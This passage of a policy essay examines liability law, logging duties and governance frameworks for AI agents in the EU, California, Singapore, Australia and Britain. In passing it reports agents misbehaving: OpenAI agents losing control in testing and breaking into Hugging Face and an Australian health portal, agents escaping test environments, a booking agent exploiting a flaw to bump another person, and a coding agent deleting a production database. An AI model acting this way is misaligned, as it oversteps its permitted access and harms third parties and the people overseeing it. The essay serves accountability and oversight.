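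In the refund case, the trail would help prove both breach and causation. The provider's test records would show whether anyone had tested the agent with a forged notice before it went on sale. The agent's log would show that it opened the email and then began paying refunds without consulting the warehouse. Without that log, the provider could suggest that a clerk had approved the refunds by mistake, and the retailer might be unable to disprove it.

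The same log would also help the provider, because it records that the head of customer service left the nightly limit blank. The provider could argue that a $1,000 cap would have saved the retailer $17,010. A business that keeps a good trail may therefore lose a case because of it.

Often the claimant doesn't hold the records. If the shop uses the agent as an online service, much of the log may be on the provider's computers, and the 400 customers in the other version of the case would have only their card statements. Legislators can give claimants a right to see the evidence, or require the company to explain itself when the evidence is missing.

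### Europe's rules on evidence and defects

The EU's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable if a defect causes certain kinds of harm. The directive covers damage suffered by individuals and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*.

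Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, as Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains. But if they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases, a claimant who would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, or its link to the damage, need only show that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut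 all these presumptions.

Suppose an agent that manages a home's heating switches it off in January, and a burst pipe does €20,000 of damage. The owner has a photograph of the thermostat set to 18 degrees and a plumber's report that the pipe froze. That evidence should make her claim plausible, and the manufacturer would then have to hand over the agent's log or face the presumption that the agent was defective.

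The rule covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so it doesn't seem to apply to a company that never kept a log. The owner would then have to rely on the other presumptions, and in her case the obvious malfunction might be enough. Without an obvious malfunction, a manufacturer that kept no records could be better off than one that did.

Singapore's drug law has a much harsher presumption, under which people found with drugs have to show that they didn't know about them. In the speech that Ng reports, Wong justified this by saying that people are "best placed to account for" what is in their possession. That reasoning is easier to accept for a company and its log, where an error costs money, than for a defendant who could face execution.

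The directive would not help in the refund case, because the retailer is a business and its loss is purely financial. The 400 wrongly charged customers would have no claim either, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, such as family photographs deleted by an agent, but not purely financial loss. It also does not cover the deletion of a company's production database. Many of the most likely harms from business agents, such as bad payments and lost orders, therefore fall outside it.

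The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered some of them. It would have applied to fault-based claims under each country's own law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European with a purely financial loss still depends on national rules, which differ between countries.

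### Companies that blame their software

A company may also argue that its AI acted independently. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for travel to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required him to apply before flying. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy.

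In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees. The tribunal wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from "a static page or a chatbot". The decision is a limited precedent for agents because it comes from a small-claims body and concerns a chatbot that took no action by itself. Moffatt had also kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Someone harmed by an agent that works inside a company's own systems will seldom have similar evidence.

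California has since ruled out this defence by statute. Under AB 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not defend themselves by asserting that it autonomously caused the harm. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It was a precaution, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which recounts Moffatt's case, identified no defendant who had succeeded with such an argument.

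The law as enacted still lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The refund agent's provider couldn't argue that the agent acted alone, but it could still point to the forged email and the blank limit.

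AB 316 doesn't make anything easier to prove, as one of the bill's supporters told the committee. A company that can no longer blame its agent may still win because the victim can't show what the agent did.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is testing what liability can achieve against a much larger defendant, OpenAI, which it sued on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's office rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had allegedly removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state hasn't yet proved these allegations.

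California's suit against OpenAI relies on two old laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights a community shares. Neither requires a contract between OpenAI and the people at risk. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, return improperly obtained money and surrender profits, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

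The suit also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control, the defendants would owe $400,000 between them, about the value of the computing used in METR's short investigation. If it counted each of a million people OpenAI had misled, they would owe $5 billion. Only a total closer to the second would be likely to affect how a company of OpenAI's size runs its tests, though court orders could matter more than either amount.

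Much of the dispute concerns records. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with published material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The company also said the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

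Those publications count in OpenAI's favour, but they can't settle the central allegation, that the company missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. To decide that, a court would need records of which alerts the monitoring produced, who received them and how those people responded, not just a log of the agents' actions.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

The California committee's analysis of AB 316 briefly explains the theory of deterrence, which is that companies have a reason to prevent harm if they might have to pay for it. The analysis includes no measurements.

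Suppose a system provider's agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $200,000 loss to other people. Better checks on incoming messages would cost $10,000 a year and reduce the chance to 2%. The checks would cut the average yearly loss from $20,000 to $4,000, a saving of $16,000, so they are worth their price.

The provider, however, considers only what it will have to pay itself. If it pays in a share q of cases, the checks save it 16,000q on average, and it buys them only if

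16,000q > 10,000, or q > 0.625

A provider that expects to pay compensation in half of all cases would save $8,000 by buying the checks. That is less than they cost, so it would leave the agent as it is. If a digital trail lets victims prove their case four times out of five, the saving rises to $12,800 and the provider buys the checks.

The calculation assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a provider that buys the checks has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. It therefore compares the $10,000 cost of the checks with the $20,000q it would expect to owe without them, and buys them if q is above 0.5. Negligence gives the stronger incentive here, but only if the court knows which checks a careful provider would have bought. IMDA's group found no settled answer to that question for agents. Strict liability leaves the choice of checks to the provider,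 which usually knows its own product better than a judge.

Either rule also depends on the provider estimating the risk correctly. If the provider believed the checks would reduce the chance of an accident only from 3% to 1%, it would expect to save at most $4,000 and would not buy them, even if victims always won in court.

### Where liability fails to deter

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) why the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough to make firms careful. One reason is that a firm can't lose more than it has. If the provider's assets are worth $50,000, the checks save it at most $4,000 a year. Even if victims won every case, the checks would pay for themselves only if the provider had more than $125,000 in assets. A few programmers can sell an agent to hundreds of shops, so how much harm a firm can do may have little to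 do with its wealth. Compulsory insurance would help, provided insurers charged more for agents without proper checks.

Large companies have the same problem with larger disasters. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one. In the catastrophes that Bengio fears most, there might be nobody left to sue. Money is also a poor remedy for some smaller harms, such as the publication of a patient's medical records.

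Shavell's other main reason is that firms often escape lawsuits, because the harm is spread thinly over many people, as when four hundred customers each lose $45, or because nobody can trace it to its source. A digital trail should make tracing easier, but the firm usually decides whether to keep one.

In the example above, the provider would rather not have a trail, even if it cost nothing. Under strict liability and without a trail, the provider pays in half of all cases, so it skips the checks and expects to lose $10,000 a year. With a trail, it spends $10,000 on the checks and expects to pay 80% of the remaining $4,000 in expected harm, for a total of $13,200. The trail would reduce the total cost to everyone from $20,000 to $14,000 but leave the provider $3,200 worse off.

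A court can reverse this by holding missing records against the provider. If a provider without a trail has to pay in 90% of cases, its best choice is to buy the checks, at an expected total cost of $13,600. Keeping the trail would then save it $400. Under negligence, a careful firm has another reason to keep records, since they may be its only proof that it took care, while a careless firm has a reason not to keep them.

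The law already punishes companies that destroy evidence. In August, state attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the July attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They warned of sanctions if it didn't, Forkast reports. But the duty to preserve evidence usually begins only when a lawsuit is likely, and it doesn't help if the company never kept a log. To address weaknesses of this kind, Shavell proposed combining liability with safety rules that apply before any accident. A duty to keep records would be one such rule.

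## What businesses are required to do and what they do

A business that deploys an AI agent can find plenty of advice on digital trails and accountability, but few laws yet require either. The retailer whose agent paid 400 fraudulent refunds would face no penalty for ignoring government guidance, but could be fined for breaking a law. A technical standard, which is a detailed specification, is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. The table shows how far one example of each covers what Bengio asked for in May.

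| | Stronger guardrails | Digital trails | Accountability for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance: Singapore's framework for agents | Limits on tools and permissions, tests, human approval of risky actions | Logs of agents' actions, protected from deletion | A person, a department or a supervising agent behind each agent |
| Standard: ISO/IEC's planned standard on AI logging | Outside its subject | Common requirements for recording events | Outside its subject |
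| Law: the EU's AI Act, for high-risk systems | Risk management, security and human oversight | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Oversight by competent people with the authority to act |

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's IMDA published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and a revised version 1.5 on 20 May, the week Bengio spoke there. More than 60 companies commented on the first version. The voluntary framework is for organisations that build or buy agents for their own use. Its four parts advise them to limit the risks before they start, make people accountable, build and test technical controls, and give users the information and training they need.

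In the first part, IMDA advises businesses to consider how bad an agent's mistakes could be and how likely they are. Mistakes are worse if the agent can change records or do things that are hard to undo, and more likely if it chooses its own steps or reads material from outside the company. The refund agent was risky by these tests because it paid out money and read email from strangers.

IMDA prefers that businesses limit agents through ordinary software rather than through instructions, which a model may not follow. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the business should block the tool. IMDA also suggests alerts when an agent uses the same tool too often in a given period. Such an alert could have exposed the refund fraud early. The agent paid 40 refunds an hour, so an alert set at 20 an hour would have gone off after half an hour, when the loss was $900, though somebody would still have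 had to respond to it.

IMDA recommends that every agent have its own identity, which others can verify cryptographically, and that the business keep a central list of its agents and their permissions. The records should show whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Employees generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

Each identity should also be linked to someone accountable, but IMDA accepts a department or a supervising agent as well as a person. This is weaker than what Bengio asked for, because a supervising agent has nothing to lose and the members of a department can each blame someone else. A business can easily fix this by making the holder of a specific post accountable, such as the head of customer service.

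IMDA advises businesses to decide first what their logs are for, then to prioritize risky actions such as payments and database changes. A business should record the user's exchanges with the agent, the tools the agent uses and the model's reasoning. It should also make sure nobody can delete the record of a failure. But IMDA sets no minimum period for keeping logs and doesn't list the fields an entry needs, so the retailer could follow the advice and still have 400 log entries that don't show where the warehouse email came from.

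IMDA also gives an example of dividing the work inside an organisation. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams design, test and monitor them, security teams set basic protections, and users follow the rules and report faults. At the retailer, this division would leave it unclear who should set a nightly cap, because leaders might consider it a technical setting and engineers a business decision. For agents from outside suppliers, IMDA recommends settling each side's duties in the contract and asking for features such as logs of tool use. If the supplier can't provide them, the business should consider another product or give the agent less to do. A small shop can't do much about a supplier's terms, but it can refuse to connect the agent to its payment system.

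### Human approval when there are too many decisions

IMDA concedes that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". It therefore wants people to approve only the important steps while software monitors the rest.

It is less clear which steps are important. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that could need approval, but it also describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. A retailer that required approval for every payment would have had a clerk check all 400 refunds, but with a minimum amount the clerk might not have checked any. Advice meant for both banks and corner shops has to be somewhat vague, but this leaves the hardest decision to the business.

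IMDA's most useful suggestion here is to check human approvers by measuring how often they reject or change an action and how long they take. Suppose 1% of refund requests are false. A clerk who sees 400 requests should reject about four, and there is a 2% chance that all 400 are genuine. If she has rejected none, she probably isn't reading them. But if only one request in 1,000 is false, the chance that all 400 are genuine is 67%, so approving them all proves very little. In that case, the business could add a few false requests to her queue to see whether she catches them.

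IMDA recommends that the software block the action by default if the approver can't be reached. This rule would have stopped the agent that released a software fix while the head of engineering was off work, if the company had enforced it in its systems.

### What companies in the framework did

The framework's case studies, of which there are more than a dozen, show how differently businesses apply the same advice. Dayos, which sells business automation, replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an agent. It first scored each type of request by how much damage a mistake could do, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample of these. It diagnoses another 30% but needs an engineer's approval to act. It doesn't touch the remaining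 10%, which include security changes. Dayos says it saves $121,000 a year in licence fees.

Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which is questionable. If an impostor talks an agent into resetting a password, the company can reset it again, but it can't undo what the impostor read in the meantime. Similarly, a shop can reverse a refund in its records long after a fraudster has spent the money, but that doesn't recover the money.

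Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, comes much closer to what Bengio wants. Before each monthly payroll, its head of human resources issues the payroll agent a signed authorisation that sets out which employees' records it may use and the most it may pay in total. Secure hardware checks every action against this authorisation and blocks anything outside it. A tamper-evident ledger records each step, including the blocked ones. The agent can't reveal employees' names or bank details because it is given reference numbers instead. Payroll is an unusually easy case, though, because the right total hardly changes from month to month.

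Singapore's GovTech held off deploying coding agents at scale while it built central logging and tested its controls against attack. In October 2025 it gave the agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. By May 2026 it was starting to extend them to other government agencies, with contractors to follow.

Most of these accounts come from the companies themselves, several of which sell the products they describe. No account gives an error rate for an agent in regular use. Google and the Singapore government were more candid about a joint test. When an agent filled in applications for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application didn't need. The logs of its reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had been told. In this small case, the trail let the testers write more specific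 instructions to address the problem.

### Whether Singapore will make its advice binding

On 6 May, the opposition politician Sylvia Lim asked the government what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied that safeguards for agents were still evolving. It said it would watch how each sector used agents, learn from other countries and adjust the framework as necessary. It named no event or date that would trigger binding rules.

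In October, after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system, Singapore's senior minister of state Tan Kiat How told Parliament that existing rules on risk management and incident reporting apply to agents (Elysia Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). The government was reviewing how to strengthen those rules for more autonomous systems, and its agencies were running trials to learn how to use agents responsibly. No Singapore agency had reported an attack by an unsupervised agent.

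Another member of parliament, Alex Yam, asked whether AI developers have to notify the local authorities promptly of an incident. Tan answered that Singapore would welcome such reports but had to protect its own systems, because criminals who adapt public models won't report anything (AsiaOne, *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'*, 2026). The fact that criminals won't report isn't a good reason to excuse companies from reporting when they know their agent has broken into somebody's system.

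Singapore has gone further with financial firms. On 7 October the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk that apply to every financial institution from October 2027. MAS expects clear accountability for AI risks but lets firms adapt their approach to the risks they face, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Banks remain accountable for AI they get from other companies, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses a bank, so banks have a much stronger reason to comply than shops have to follow IMDA's advice.

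The MAS guidelines cover all kinds of AI. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents (Benicia Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). It had already proposed in July that agents in financial services should pass more safety checks before they carry out a task (CNA, *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services*, 2026). In November, its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers that there weren't enough safeguards to ensure that agents act safely and follow instructions (AsiaOne, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, 2026).

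Businesses can also get help with testing. On 14 October, IMDA launched a starter kit for checking whether an agent reached the right result and how it got there, partly by analysing its logs. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes a case in Australia that shows why both checks matter. An agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test of the result alone might have counted this as a success.

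IMDA announced the first five accredited testing companies the same day. Four of them, including PwC Singapore and Knovel Engineering, are among the firms IMDA thanks for helping with the framework. They should know the subject well, but accreditation doesn't make a tester independent of the client who pays for the test.

### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act makes part of this advice law. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is more demanding than IMDA's option of naming a department, though the person who oversees a system isn't necessarily accountable for it.

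Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The law covers AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, and AI that works as a safety component of products such as machinery. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered. The refund agent would not be, and neither would most agents that reorder stock, book travel or write software. The logging duty probably would not have applied to the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database either. The EU chose its categories to protect people's safety and fundamental rights, so an agent can cost a business a lot of money without being high-risk.

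The logging duty is also fairly general. Logs have to help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation, but for most uses the Act doesn't list what each log must record. Technical standards are supposed to supply those details. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. A rejected job applicant who first suspects discrimination after eight months could find that the employer has lawfully deleted them.

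These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The standards weren't ready, and in 2026 the EU postponed the start to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a company that uses a hiring agent can prepare its logs, but the Act doesn't require it to.

### Proposals in Australia and Britain

Some of the newest proposals mention agents directly. The Australian ones followed the incident that Singapore's parliament had discussed, in which an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system in June. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August and told the authorities some weeks later. The public learned of it in September. In October a parliamentary committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry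 calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of AI and cybersecurity. Officials will consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, but the review created no duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The parliamentary committee's final report, published later that month, made more than 40 recommendations, including an AI safety regulator, which the prime minister had already proposed. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that none of them is law yet.

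A reporting deadline would make a digital trail more useful. Even if OpenAI had kept a perfect record of the June break-in, it would not have helped the Australian authorities until the company told them what had happened. But these proposals are aimed chiefly at companies that develop powerful models, and would add little to what a retailer has to do when someone deceives its refund agent.

Two committees of the British Parliament have also found gaps in the law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, cites agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. The missing measures it lists include mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous AI, and compensation for victims. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that developers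 are too free to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, and that responsibility should lie with whoever can best prevent the harm.

That conclusion is also a fair criticism of Singapore's framework, which addresses the organisations that deploy agents, although a retailer can't retrain the model.

### What developers disclose and what businesses report

Businesses can choose agents carefully only if developers tell them enough about those agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 leading agents and asked their developers for corrections. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. For many of the agents sold to businesses,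 the public documents didn't make clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs.

A developer may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing, so these figures measure disclosure, not safety. They still matter to buyers, who can't tell a careful developer from a careless one without asking. Large customers may get private answers that a small shop wouldn't.

Figures on what businesses do are less reliable. Two surveys on IMDA's reading list give a rough idea, but both come from companies with something to sell and use answers collected in 2025.

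| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, *State of AI in the Enterprise* | 3,235 senior business and IT leaders in 24 countries | 23% used agents at least moderately; about 21% had a mature way of governing them | Sells advice on AI |
| LangChain, *State of Agent Engineering* | More than 1,300 people, many of whom build agents | 57% had agents in regular use; 89% had some way of observing them; 62% could inspect individual steps | Sells tools for building and observing agents |

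The difference between 23% and 57% is probably due largely to who answered. Businesses that respond to a survey by a maker of agent software are more likely than businesses in general to use agents and to record what the agents do. Deloitte's figure is the better guide to large companies. However, "mature" is the respondents' own description, and executives may not know what every department has set up.

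Records that help engineers find faults may not satisfy an outsider, so LangChain's 89% also doesn't show that nine in ten businesses have the digital trail Bengio asked for. Neither survey's headline figures show how many businesses have named someone to answer for each agent.

The surveys are also old for a technology that changes this quickly. By June 2026, financial firms were already using agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. That month, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called for tighter controls on agents and warned that the risks can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

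### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

A regulator can correct voluntary guidance quickly. IMDA revised its framework after four months to cover the risks of several agents working together and ways to detect careless approvals. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's logging duties will start more than six and a half years later. Guidance can also suit different businesses. Terminal 3's total limit works because payroll is predictable, but the same limit could stop a shop from paying honest customers after a warehouse fire.

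IMDA's advice doesn't reach businesses that never read it, however often IMDA revises it. The companies that sent in comments and case studies were probably already among the more careful ones. A careless company also has a financial reason not to change, since records can help a victim sue it. Unlike guidance, a law can remove that reason if a regulator has the staff to enforce it and the fine is larger than what the company saves by breaking it.

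Binding rules also give an injured person more to rely on. If an agent wrongly charges a customer, the customer can argue that the shop ignored IMDA's advice, and a court may treat this as evidence of carelessness, but ignoring the advice isn't unlawful in itself. If the law required a log, failing to keep one would be a breach. Jasmin Lau told Parliament in November that agents "can act for us, but they cannot answer for us", AsiaOne reported. She wants someone always to be answerable for what an agent does, which voluntary guidance can't guarantee.

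The best objection to binding rules is that they can require the wrong thing. A law requiring a person to approve every payment would have put a clerk's name on all 400 refunds but might not have stopped any of them. Detailed rules also cost a shop with one agent proportionately more than a bank with thousands. Tan Nai Lun (2026) reports in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* that Singapore's minister of state Alvin Tan wants guardrails in finance to be proportionate to the risk. In the same article Menon, the former head of MAS, asks why an AI agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager.

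These positions are compatible if the law requires only a few results and leaves the methods to guidance and standards. It could require a business to keep a record that an outsider can check, name a person who can stop the agent, and report serious incidents by a deadline. The duties could begin once an agent can move more than a set amount of money in a day or open sensitive records. At a threshold of $1,000 a day, the retailer could have either set a nightly cap below that amount and avoided these duties, or left the cap blank and named someone accountable for the agent.
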